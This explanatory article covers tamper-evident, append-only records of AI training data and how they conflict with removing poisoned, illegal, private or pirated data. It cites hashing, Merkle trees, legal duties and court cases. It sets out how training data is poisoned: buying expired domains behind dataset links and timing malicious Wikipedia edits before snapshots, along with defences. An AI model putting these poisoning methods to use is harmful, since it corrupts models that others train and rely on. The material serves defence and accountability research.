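# Why immutable training data records conflict with removing poisoned or harmful data

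## What is an append-only record of training data?

An append-only record of training data is a log of what went into an AI model. People can add entries, but nobody can change or remove an old one without detection, so the record is usually called "immutable". Language models learn from billions of documents, most of which nobody at the developer has read. An append-only record lets outsiders check later whether the developer has changed its account of those documents. The US National Security Agency recommends cryptographically signed, append-only ledgers for tracking changes to data, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the agency's guidance, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

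Some of that data later has to be removed, though, because it turns out to be poisoned (planted or altered to make the model misbehave), illegal to possess, private or dangerous. The log is designed so that nothing can be removed from it unnoticed, which may make it a bad place for such material, depending on what the log contains and where else the material went.

### From web crawl to training run

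Most large training sets begin with a crawl of the web. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes a new crawl most months, and its October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages, or about 371 tebibytes of content. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the next steps in unusual detail.

The Olmo team stripped the web markup from 104 Common Crawl dumps, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam and adult sites, documents of unusual length, repetitive documents and those not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Software then computed a fingerprint of each document's text and discarded exact repeats. This left 12.8 billion documents, so each distinct text had appeared about three times on average. Another pass removed near-copies, keeping the most recently crawled version of each, and a final pass cut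 long passages that recurred in many places, leaving 9.7 billion documents. From these and smaller collections of code, mathematics and academic papers, the team sampled a final mix of about 6 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads as numbers.

Before training, developers tokenise the text, which turns it into a long sequence of integers. They then pack it by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into blocks of equal length. Each document is now a stretch of integers inside a block, perhaps split across two, rather than a separate file that someone could find and delete.

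Copies of the same data accumulate as datasets are built and shared. *Olmo 3* lists a pool of 9 trillion tokens, the 6-trillion-token mix and a 150-billion-token mix for experiments, all drawn from the same sources. Datasets also reuse data from one another. Part of Olmo 3's web text came already extracted from DCLM-pool, another group's collection. Its arXiv papers came from Proof-Pile-2, which had taken them from RedPajama. Common Crawl has put its April 2026 archive on the hosting site Hugging Face as well as on Amazon's servers.

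Removing a document requires tracing it through all of these steps, and cleaning makes that harder. Deduplication keeps one copy of a text under one web address, so a removal request that gives a different address may turn up nothing even though the text is still in the data. The pipeline also trims documents, so the version that reached the model may not match the page the crawler fetched. A useful provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from and what was done to it, has to connect those versions.

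### Hashes, chains and trees

The fingerprints are hashes, which are short fixed-length values computed from data. If the data changes at all, so does its hash. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) give examples for the widely used function SHA-256 in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Both are 64 characters long, and the hash of an entire library would be too. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its hash, except by guessing the input and checking. Finding two inputs with the same hash is also impractical. Yaga and colleagues calculate that the whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would need about 36 trillion years to produce one such pair.

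A hash chain is a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 6. Correcting that value changes the hash of entry 6, which then no longer matches the value stored in entry 7, and so on to the end of the log.

A Merkle tree gives the same protection with far less to check. It hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any item would change the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such a tree for public logs of the certificates that establish a website's identity, along with two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an item is in the tree by supplying only the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. For the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's final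 mix, that proof would need at most 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. A consistency proof shows that an earlier version of the log survives unaltered at the start of the present one. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach) calls for the same two guarantees from a log whose operator is not trusted.

The tree doesn't protect against tampering if one company stores it and nobody else has seen the root. The company can edit an entry, recompute the hashes above it and present the result as the original. Only an outsider who has an earlier root can detect the change.

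A blockchain meets that requirement by keeping copies of a hash-chained ledger on many computers, which follow shared rules to agree on each new block of entries. Anyone may write to a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin, while an owner or consortium decides who may write to a permissioned one. A transparency log is simpler because one operator runs it, publishing signed roots that outsiders save and compare. The operator might still show different versions to different people, so Laurie and colleagues accept that users must treat the log as a trusted party. One remedy, in the design notes for *System Transparency Front-End (STFE)* (2021), is for independent witnesses to countersign a root only if it is consistent with what they saw before.

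Being hard to change and making changes detectable are separate properties of a record. The draft of NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* called blockchains "immutable", but in the final text Yaga and colleagues call them "tamper evident and tamper resistant" and add that immutability is "not strictly true". Someone who controls most of a permissionless network's block-producing power can replace recent blocks, though this takes more resources the older the blocks are. The owners of a permissioned chain can legitimately replace any number of blocks. In 2016, after a thief took about $50 million through a flawed program on the Ethereum blockchain, a clear majority of the currency's holders voted for a new version of the ledger that returned the money. The old version continued as Ethereum Classic, so everyone could see the change.

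The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also uses "tamperproof" in this weaker sense, meaning that any update or removal can be detected. This is the sense that matters for training data. The operator of a transparency log could delete an entry, but could not then go on producing proofs that match the roots other people have saved.

### What people write into the record

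An entry can contain the payload, meaning the text, image or file itself. Common Crawl's archive comes close to this case. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its executive director, Skrenta (2025), describes its files as an immutable format that the organisation cannot edit after publication "without breaking their integrity". Common Crawl leaves unwanted pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. Because the archive holds the data itself, an operator who refuses to alter it is also refusing to delete the data.

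Most proposals for recording AI training data keep the data itself out of the record. *Blockchain Ledgers for Tracking Datasets Used in Training AI Models* (Porter and Kolga, 2024) proposes storing a hash of the dataset, a link to its location and its usage policy on a blockchain. The link alone is weak evidence of what the dataset contained, because whoever controls the address can change what is there. The hash does identify the exact content, but if a single hash covers the whole dataset, the remaining data no longer matches it once one document is removed.

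A Merkle tree avoids that by giving each item its own hash. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a provider really performed the training it was paid for, puts only Merkle roots on the blockchain and keeps the training data and model checkpoints in ordinary off-chain storage, where people can delete them. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) does the same with logs of what a machine-learning pipeline did. Size alone gives designers a reason to store hashes instead of data. SHA-256 hashes for all 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's web pool would fill about 310 gigabytes, under 1% of the 36.5 terabytes of text. Another reason, according to the *STFE* notes, is that a log of bare checksums is harder to poison with harmful content because submitters control so few of its bytes.

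An entry may also hold a commitment, a published value that binds its maker to some data without revealing it. A plain hash hides the data only if nobody can guess the input, so designers often mix in a secret random value called a salt.

Finally, the record can include a description of each example, such as its source, licence, date and processing steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each training example, its label and a description of this sort together into a single value. Once the example's text is deleted, nobody can recompute the hash, so nobody can use it to check the licence or source. Hashing the text and the description separately, then hashing the two results together, would avoid this problem. Descriptions can also cause problems themselves, because a web address may contain a person's name or link directly to the offending file.

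The cryptography protects an entry from change, whatever the entry holds, but doesn't show that it was true to begin with. Somebody could keep a perfect log of training that never took place. As transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which combines a Merkle root over the training set with a hash-chained ledger of the training, claims only integrity for the record.

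### Four documents under one root

Take a training set of four documents, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs and publishes the root:

```
a = H(A)    b = H(B)    c = H(C)    d = H(D)
left = H(a, b)          right = H(c, d)
root = H(left, right)
```

Suppose C proves to be poisoned. The developer erases its text from every disk but leaves the hash c in the log. An auditor can still combine a, b, c and d in the same pairs and get the published root, because every row above the bottom one is calculated from hashes, not from the documents' text. The auditor can also check A, B and D against their own hashes, but c is now a 64-character value that matches none of the developer's files. Anyone who kept a copy of C can still hash it and prove that it was once in the set.

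Now suppose the developer deletes c too. Nobody can compute "right" or the root from the entries any more. A tree rebuilt from A, B and D has the root H(left, d), which is a different number. The developer also can't prove that D is in the log, although nothing was wrong with D, because its inclusion proof consisted of c and "left". A and B remain provable if the developer saved the value "right". If the log had since grown to a million documents, nobody could recompute any root published after C was added from the entries, since c feeds into all of them, but they could still recompute the earlier roots.

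The developer could publish a new root for the three remaining documents. But without c, people who saved the old root could not check that only C had been removed, and would have to trust the developer.

Data can sometimes be removed even from a log that holds full texts. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to building such logs, warns that nobody can remove submitted data without destroying the log, but adds in a footnote that the operator could replace an entry with one that holds only the original's hash, if the log's rules allow such entries. The root would not change, and anyone monitoring the entries would see the replacement.

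Immutability applies only to what is written into the record, which may not include the training data itself. If the developer logged only hashes of the text, they can still delete the text. If they logged the text itself, deletion depends on rules written beforehand and, on a blockchain, also on everyone who holds a copy.

### Three places to remove it from

Data that must be removed may be in the stored copies, which include the crawl archive, the filtered pools, the packed blocks and the datasets that other groups built from them. It may be in the record, either as full text or as a hash or description that is itself a problem. It may also have affected the trained model's parameters, which deleting a file does not change. Making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data is a separate task called machine unlearning.

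*Redactable Blockchains* (Calandra, Bernardo and colleagues, 2025) describes an "immutability dilemma": people trust a ledger because nobody can alter it, but that also means nobody can remove personal or illegal material from it. The paper surveys ledgers that authorised parties can edit, mostly using chameleon hashes, which let the holder of a secret key replace data without changing the hash. The dilemma arises when the offending material is stored in the ledger itself, which is often not the case for training data. An append-only record of training data therefore raises three questions: what it prevents anyone from deleting, when it makes removal easier, and which designs let a developer keep the record and still delete the data.

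## What is gained by a record that cannot be altered?

A developer writes most of a training data record before anyone knows which entries will matter. Suppose somebody discovers two years later that an attacker planted one of the websites in the crawl. People at the company may want to change the record because it shows that one of them skipped a check or that a manager approved the source despite a warning, and they have the access to do so. If the record is append-only, and outsiders saved its root when the entries were new, nobody at the company can rewrite those entries undetected.

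The case for immutability is strongest when the people who keep a record have a reason to falsify it. Fixed records also help against outsiders, and the best-documented example is an attack on image datasets.

### Buying an expired domain

Many image datasets contain no images. The maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion of them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between listing and downloading. They called the attack split-view poisoning:

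1. The maintainer finds a harmless picture on the web and adds its address and caption to the list.
2. The owner of the domain name stops paying for it, and the name expires.
3. The attacker searches the published list for addresses on expired domains and buys one of the domains.
4. The attacker puts a different picture at the old address.
5. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's picture with the original caption, while people who downloaded it earlier still have the original picture.

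The list itself never changes, so a Merkle root over its addresses and captions would still match.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. An attack may need far fewer. The team simulated one on its own copy of the dataset by replacing 1,000 images, all from domains that were for sale for $1,000 in total, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a picture the team had chosen, even though the captions were unchanged.

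To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

To defend against this attack, the maintainer hashes each picture when collecting it and publishes the hash beside the address. The downloader then hashes whatever arrives and discards it if the two values differ. This stops the attack if people run the check. Two older collections of face photographs did come with hashes, but nearly all the download scripts in use ignored them. After the team's warning, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the team added a checking option to the most popular download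 tool. Such hashes later proved useful for finding illegal images too.

### When the hash matches but the data is bad

A hash can show only that data hasn't changed since it was hashed, so it matters what was hashed and when. LAION-5B already came with hashes before the warning, but they covered only the text of each image's web address and caption, so the image itself could change without affecting the hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* has a similar weakness. Its Merkle root covers a list of document IDs, so unless those IDs are themselves hashes of the documents, someone could replace a document's text without changing the root.

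Timing matters because a hash records whatever was at the address when the hash was computed. COYO-700M, another list of image addresses, took nearly a year to collect. When it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. If the hashes had not been computed until release, any picture an attacker had swapped in by then would have been recorded as the original.

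Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that hashing at collection can't stop. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles twice a month. Its software copies the articles in a predictable order, so the team could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could make a malicious edit just before then. Volunteers might undo the edit within the hour, but the snapshot would keep it, and the snapshot's hash would still match. The team estimated that, without other obstacles, an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though limits on rapid editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

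Here the immutability of the snapshot helps the attacker. One proposed remedy is for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before making it final. According to the team's figures, volunteers undo about 50% of the edits that are eventually reverted within five minutes, and 90% within a day. The delay wouldn't help with an edit so subtle that no moderator noticed it.

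The hash check also rejects a lot of good data. The team had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images that they first downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, recompressed or otherwise altered the rest, so a strict check would have thrown away 62% of the images still available. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

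Split-view poisoning is mainly a problem for datasets distributed as links. Common Crawl distributes copies of the pages, so someone who later buys a page's domain can't change the copy in an old crawl. But a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with, so its hashes can show that a page is the one the crawler fetched, but not whether an attacker had already poisoned it.

### Tampering from the inside

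An employee may be able to edit the list of hashes, unlike someone who buys an expired domain. If an engineer replaces a file in the training data and puts the new file's hash in the company's database, every later check against that database will pass. To detect the change, outsiders need an earlier root hash to compare with the database.

Carlini and colleagues' main defence assumes that dataset maintainers are honest and give everyone the same list. For the longer term, they recommended public logs for datasets, like those for website certificates, so that a compromised maintainer couldn't give different lists to different people.

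*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system for a harder case, in which a developer rents computing power from a provider that may have malicious staff. Each processing step runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's owner can't easily interfere with. When the step ends, the system signs a statement of what code ran, with hashes of all its inputs and outputs. Each statement also includes the hash of the previous one and is stored in an append-only Merkle tree, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its data. If the provider's staff altered the dataset between two steps, the output hash of the first would not match the input hash of the second.

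In preliminary tests on fine-tuning two fairly small language models, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. The design still requires trust in the log's operator and the hardware. Spoczynski and colleagues also note that supporting graphics processors, which do most AI training, was difficult. They suggest storing the datasets off-chain and putting only signatures and cryptographic proofs on a distributed ledger.

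An unalterable record doesn't help if an employee slips poisoned documents into the data before the first entry, or if the operator leaves entries out of the log. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, which describes a logging system called FG-Trac, explicitly excludes the case where an operator suppresses logging before the system commits the entries to a blockchain.

Insiders also make decisions that a file hash would not capture. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose logging approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside technical events. They imagine a bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version was running and who approved it, but in many companies that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads.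 Most of the benefit to them would come from having the record at all, and immutability matters once they suspect that somebody changed it.

### What security agencies recommend

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) calls for a signed, "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes". The agency wrote the document with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies say such a ledger helps trace maliciously modified data to its source and helps ensure that no single party can manipulate the data undetected.

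That passage is about a record of changes, but a later one covers the data itself. Once an organisation has taken data in, the agencies want it stored in an append-only, signed database "where feasible", with each edited version of an item added as a new entry. They also say "there may be a need to delete older material that is no longer relevant", but don't explain how to delete something from an append-only database. They advise organisations to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check, so a careless deletion might stop training.

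The same document also advises organisations to filter out poisoned examples before training, remove inaccurate information where feasible, and avoid storing suspicious data. The agencies evidently want both unalterable records and the removal of bad data, and the qualification "where feasible" leaves each organisation to reconcile the two.

Newer guidance puts more weight on checking data before accepting it. In March 2026, seven national agencies updated and co-signed Australia's guidelines on AI supply chains. The additions include quarantining and testing AI data before full adoption, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). Quarantine suits an append-only record because, like the delay to Wikipedia's snapshots, it lets people discard bad data before anything about it becomes permanent.

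They will miss some, however. CPO Magazine objected to the 2025 advice, arguing that nobody can screen all the data a large language model needs. Developers will therefore find some bad data only after training, and they will then need to know where it came from. According to AI News, ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers who train on public data to document the address of each source and when they acquired the data, partly so that investigators can look into suspected poisoning later.

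### Finding one contributor's data

An address and a date identify a source, but not necessarily the lines of a training file that came from it. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool for linking the two. Machine unlearning methods start from a forget set, the training examples whose influence someone wants to remove, and researchers usually take that set as given. In practice, a contributor asks a company to remove "my work", and the company has to find it among documents it has already cleaned, tokenised and packed.

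OriginBlame keeps its records in three layers:

- The author layer holds each contributor's name and email address, an ID computed from the two, and a tag showing whether the person has withdrawn their work.
- The section layer holds each source file's path, licence and year, with the IDs of its authors.
- The document index holds a hash of each line in the training file and points to the sections that the line came from.

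To find a person's data, the software looks up the author's sections, then the lines in those sections. It can also hash a line and look up who wrote it. For packed data, a separate token index lists how many tokens each document produced, in order. Adding up the counts gives the position of any document in the packed file.

Xue tested the tool on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia, with 482,543 contributors. Recording provenance slowed one common data-processing framework by 1.3% to 4.0% and another by 2.1% to 19.0%, and increased storage by roughly a quarter to a third. On source code from the Linux kernel, the second framework slowed by as much as 41%. In the largest Wikipedia test, finding one author's tokens took 69 milliseconds. That test had 712 million tokens, and Olmo 3's training mix is about 8,000 times larger, so the time and storage needed at full scale are still unknown.

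Xue's summary describes a reduction in over-deletion "from 101× to 1.3×", but the detailed results show that both figures describe the old method, applied to different people, rather than a comparison of the old method with the new one. Xue took a sample of 10,000 records and asked what would happen if a company with no record-level provenance had to discard all of them to remove one author. For HuangQQ, who had worked on 99 records, the company would delete 101 times as many records as necessary. For InternetArchiveBot, an automated account that had worked on 7,953, it would delete 1.3 times as many. With OriginBlame, the new method, the company would delete only the 99 records in the first case and the 7,953 in the second.

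This preserves far more of the sample when the contributor being removed is small. It makes little difference for the bot, because removing its work removes four-fifths of the sample anyway. Every record by the four contributors Xue examined came from a page with several authors, so even the precise deletion removes other people's writing.

Xue then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on questions and answers generated from 10,000 of the pages, and tried to make it unlearn some of that data. For each of three contributors, Xue compared three forget sets: that person's records, whole pages they had worked on, and the same number of records picked at random. The main measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Successful unlearning should raise perplexity on the forget set and leave it unchanged on everything else.

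With one unlearning method, Xue did less damage to the model by using the contributors' own records as the forget set than by using random ones. Perplexity on the text to be kept rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 with the contributors' records, and to about 7.5 with random records. But for two of the three contributors, the random records also produced more forgetting (8.2 and 8.3, against 7.3), so the contributors' records may have done less damage partly because they changed the model less. For the same two people, using whole pages did even less damage than using their own records. A second unlearning method barely made the model forget anything.

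Xue ran each test only once and puts more weight on the direction of the effect than on its size. The more worrying result is that the model retained much of what it had learned. Before unlearning, it could complete 76% of the answers when given part of them. After Xue applied the first method to the contributors' own records, the figures were 50%, 79% and 88%. OriginBlame can identify which records to target, but removing what a model learned from them is a separate, harder problem.

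Its deletions from the stored data can also be reversed. When an author withdraws, the software sets a tag to "true", and the operator can set it back. A "purge" deletes the tagged lines from the training file, but another command restores them from an archive. Anyone who has to destroy data would also need to erase the archive and any other copies. Entries in the token index can't be removed at all, for a reason unrelated to security. Each document's position depends on the counts before it, so the software can only mark entries as withdrawn.

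### Detail and immutability

OriginBlame's records are plain text files that the operator can edit. The tool keeps an append-only log of administrative actions, but routine maintenance rotates that log, and Xue describes no published root that outsiders could compare it with. Everything the tool achieved in these tests came from the detail of its records.

The FG-Trac paper makes the same distinction, saying that without the blockchain its system would provide "traceability, but not verifiable traceability". A useful test of any claimed benefit is whether it would remain if the developer could secretly edit the record.

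| Task | What the record must contain | If the developer could secretly edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Find all the data from one author or website | The source of each example | Still works if the developer is honest |
| Find every model trained on a bad dataset | The dataset version used in each run | Still works if the developer is honest |
| Notice that a link now leads to something else | A hash of each item from the time of collection | Works against outsiders, fails against insiders |
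| Check that everyone received the same dataset | A root that everyone can compare | Fails |
| Show who approved a source, and when | Signed and dated entries | Fails, because entries could disappear |
| Settle a dispute over what the developer logged | Dated hashes of the data | Fails |

Removal depends most on the first two tasks. For the second, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims that tie a model's exact files to the datasets and versions behind it. When a dataset turns out to be bad, a developer can use these claims to look up the affected models. The later tasks in the table are about convincing someone who doesn't trust the developer. Showing that training used the listed data requires a different kind of proof.

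Neither property guarantees that a record is complete. Salas (2026), in *Change-Provenant Supervision*, tested this with 80 training examples that depended on a set of written policies. Six policy changes produced 40 cases in which an example became invalid. Software that followed the recorded links between policies and examples found all 40. Salas then deleted one important link for each change, and the software found only 34. The records still passed every integrity check, since nothing in them had changed after they were sealed. Checking every remaining example directly against the new policies exposed the problem. For a company removing poisoned data, the equivalent would be to search the data itself as well as look up the source in the log.

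Detailed records also have drawbacks, and immutability makes some of them worse. When the FG-Trac team logged every event in training a small image classifier, the log reached 1.2 gigabytes, more than six times the size of the 60,000 tiny images it described. A log that can locate a person's work also has to identify that person, and OriginBlame uses names and email addresses. Xue suggests that operators with sensitive data delete those fields and keep the link to real identities in a separate encrypted file. They can do that because the files are editable. If the names were in an append-only ledger, nobody could delete this personal data, even for someone who had used the ledger to get their work removed.

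## What has to be removed, and what has to be kept?

A developer may have to remove a contributor's name, a poisoned web page or an illegal photograph from a training set, but each involves different work. The developer may only need to stop training on the data, or may have to destroy every copy. Sometimes links and descriptions must also be deleted, and sometimes the aim is to end the data's influence on a model already trained on it.

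| Data | What removal means | Who requires it | How fast | What may stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Stop training on it and undo its effect on models | Mostly the developer | Before the next training run | A quarantined sample |
| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Report it, destroy the copies and remove links to it | Criminal law | US reports: as soon as reasonably possible | Hashes, and the reported files in a sealed store |
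| Intimate images of adults, published without consent | Take down the image and known identical copies | US federal law, for platforms | Within 48 hours of a valid request | Hashes for spotting new uploads |
| Personal data | Erase it from the data and usually from the record | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Without undue delay | Whatever a legal duty or legal claim requires |
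| Pirated copies | Destroy the files and any copies made from them | A court or a settlement | Set case by case | A list of the works, and lawful copies |
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Keep a model from learning or using it | Mostly the developer | Ideally before training | Often the text itself |

Developers largely set their own rules for poisoned data and dangerous knowledge. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have measures against poisoning where appropriate, but it sets no deadline for deleting a poisoned file. Dangerous knowledge, such as a method for making a virus more infectious, may come from a published paper that anyone can lawfully own. Deleting the developer's copy achieves little by itself, because the worry is what the model can tell its users. Filtering the data before training can help. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing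 AI-generated abuse images, cites several studies in which filtering reduced a model's harmful capabilities.

### Illegal images and the links to them

Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. In the US, simple possession carries up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the images show a child under 12, according to a summary of the US Code's *Title 18, §2252A*. Someone who had fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. For a parallel offence, the person must also not have kept the images or let anyone except the police see them (US Code, 2020). A developer who finds three illegal images among billions cannot use this defence. The offence requires knowledge, so an audit that finds the images changes the developer's legal position. In Germany, only individuals can be criminally liable (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026, *Criminal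 Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*), so the risk falls on whoever is legally responsible for the company.

Finding the images also creates a duty to report them. Under the US Code's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, an online provider that learns of apparent CSAM must tell the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, "as soon as reasonably possible". A large provider that knowingly fails to report it faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. Kale and colleagues say these duties apply to AI developers and to the platforms that host AI tools. But the statute doesn't require anyone to search for the material, which gives developers some legal reason not to look.

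Under the statute, a provider that files a report must preserve its contents for a year, along with related files that give context. The US Congress extended this period from 90 days in 2024. The provider must store the material securely and limit staff access to what the preservation duty requires. It may keep the material for longer, but only to help reduce online child exploitation. The provider therefore has to remove a reported image from the training set while keeping a copy in an evidence store. A copy in a public archive, or on a ledger that many computers replicate, could hardly meet those limits on access.

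Converting the image to another format doesn't solve the problem. A related US law on obscene images defines "visual depiction" to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image" (GovInfo). *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that official guidance in both the US and the UK treats such data as equivalent to the image. That would presumably cover a picture that a developer has compressed or packed into a training file.

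The UK guidance, which the communications regulator Ofcom wrote for online services, also covers web addresses that link to CSAM. So if a provenance record lists the address of each image, as LAION-5B does, some entries may have to be deleted. A hash is safer to keep because nobody can turn it back into the picture. NCMEC gives developers hashes of known CSAM to search for matches.

Mai and colleagues consider it an open question whether a trained model could also count as convertible data. A zip file corresponds exactly to the image inside it, whereas a model's parameters hold patterns learned from the whole training set. Image generators memorise some pictures, but apparently not many. One study that Mai and colleagues cite found 109 near-copies among 350,000 of the most-duplicated training examples.

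The same laws limit who can check a removal. According to Kale and colleagues, developers can use hashes of CSAM but generally can't look at the images or train on them. In certain cases they may extract numerical summaries of images detected on their own platforms and use them to build detection software. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold the images and give other institutions limited, secure access to build detection tools, but they can't test what a generative model will produce. The police can do both, though they may lack the money or expertise. An outside auditor who doubts that a deleted file was illegal can't simply ask the developer for a copy.

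Testing the model instead is also difficult. A 2026 UK law lets the government authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM, but Mai and colleagues report that the scheme is not yet operational. The US has no equivalent. Such tests matter because a model might produce illegal images even if its developer had removed every illegal image from the training data. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none of blond people wearing glasses. The generators could still produce images of blond people in glasses. A model might combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography in the same way.

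The law is less strict about possessing intimate images of adults. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute such an image without consent, but not to possess it. Platforms must act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. This removal duty applies more naturally to a website that hosts datasets than to a developer's private disks. In Europe, though, the image is also personal data, so the person in it can ask the developer to erase it.

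### Destroying pirated books

In copyright cases, the duty to destroy a file can depend on where it came from as well as on what it contains. The AI developer Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and also held scanned copies of books. After authors sued, the company agreed in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) for Bartz v. Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the downloaded files and any copies that originated from them, but it keeps its scanned copies, even of the same books.

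Anthropic had 30 days from final judgment to destroy the files and certify in writing that it had done so, unless another legal duty required it to keep them. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) entered judgment on July 20, 2026, so the deadline was August 19.

To comply, Anthropic has to know where each copy came from. The text extracted from a pirated file could match the text of a scan word for word. The two would then have the same hash, so only a provenance record would show which one to destroy.

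The lawyers also needed a record of the books to decide whom to pay. They drew up a list of 482,460 works, with each one's title, author, publisher and registration number. By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 91% of the works. Destroying the pirated files doesn't affect this list, so a detailed record of what Anthropic downloaded will remain.

The destruction duty covers files, not models. Anthropic states in the agreement that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of its commercially released language models. If Anthropic had published the root of an append-only training record before the lawsuit, the authors would have had something to check that statement against, although a record can be incomplete.

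### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further by requiring companies to delete models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy algorithms derived from information the company had collected from consumers without proper notice and consent, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel.

A later settlement required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete, within 90 days, every model or algorithm it had built "in whole or in part" from user data it had collected illegally. Everalbum reported in January 2022 that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024).

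The FTC then reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over children's data. They had to pay $1.5 million and delete the data and any models built with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggests that model deletion may become a standard penalty, even when the models are "not the real issue". The FTC has since required Amazon's Ring to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* reports.

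EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* justifies model deletion on the grounds that a business should not keep profiting from models it built with data it had no right to use. Deleting only the data would leave the company with most of what it had gained. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid extended the remedy to a company whose use of facial recognition was itself the problem. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal analysis, therefore distinguishes data-based orders from use-based ones.

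Read literally, "in whole or in part" would require deleting a language model because of one unlawful document among billions. None of these cases tested that reading on a general-purpose model, which would cost far more to replace than a photo app's face recognition. A court might well be reluctant to apply it, but a developer facing such an order would still need to find out which of its models had used the data. Anthropic had to trace the copies of a file, and Everalbum had to trace the models built from its users' photos. Both tasks require some record of where the data was copied or used.

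### When a company may not delete

Deleting data early can also cause legal trouble. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, and the company made two datasets from them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. When authors later sued, OpenAI told them it had deleted the datasets because it was no longer using the data.

In June 2025 OpenAI tried to withdraw that explanation and replaced its earlier letters with versions that left it out. Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) describes the long argument that followed over whether the company had to disclose its lawyers' messages about the deletion. OpenAI recovered versions of the datasets, but the authors say these are incomplete.

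Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI must disclose the messages. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World wrote "Damned if you do, damned if you don't" in *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025). It compared the ruling with the Anthropic case, where the judge had faulted the company for keeping pirated books permanently.

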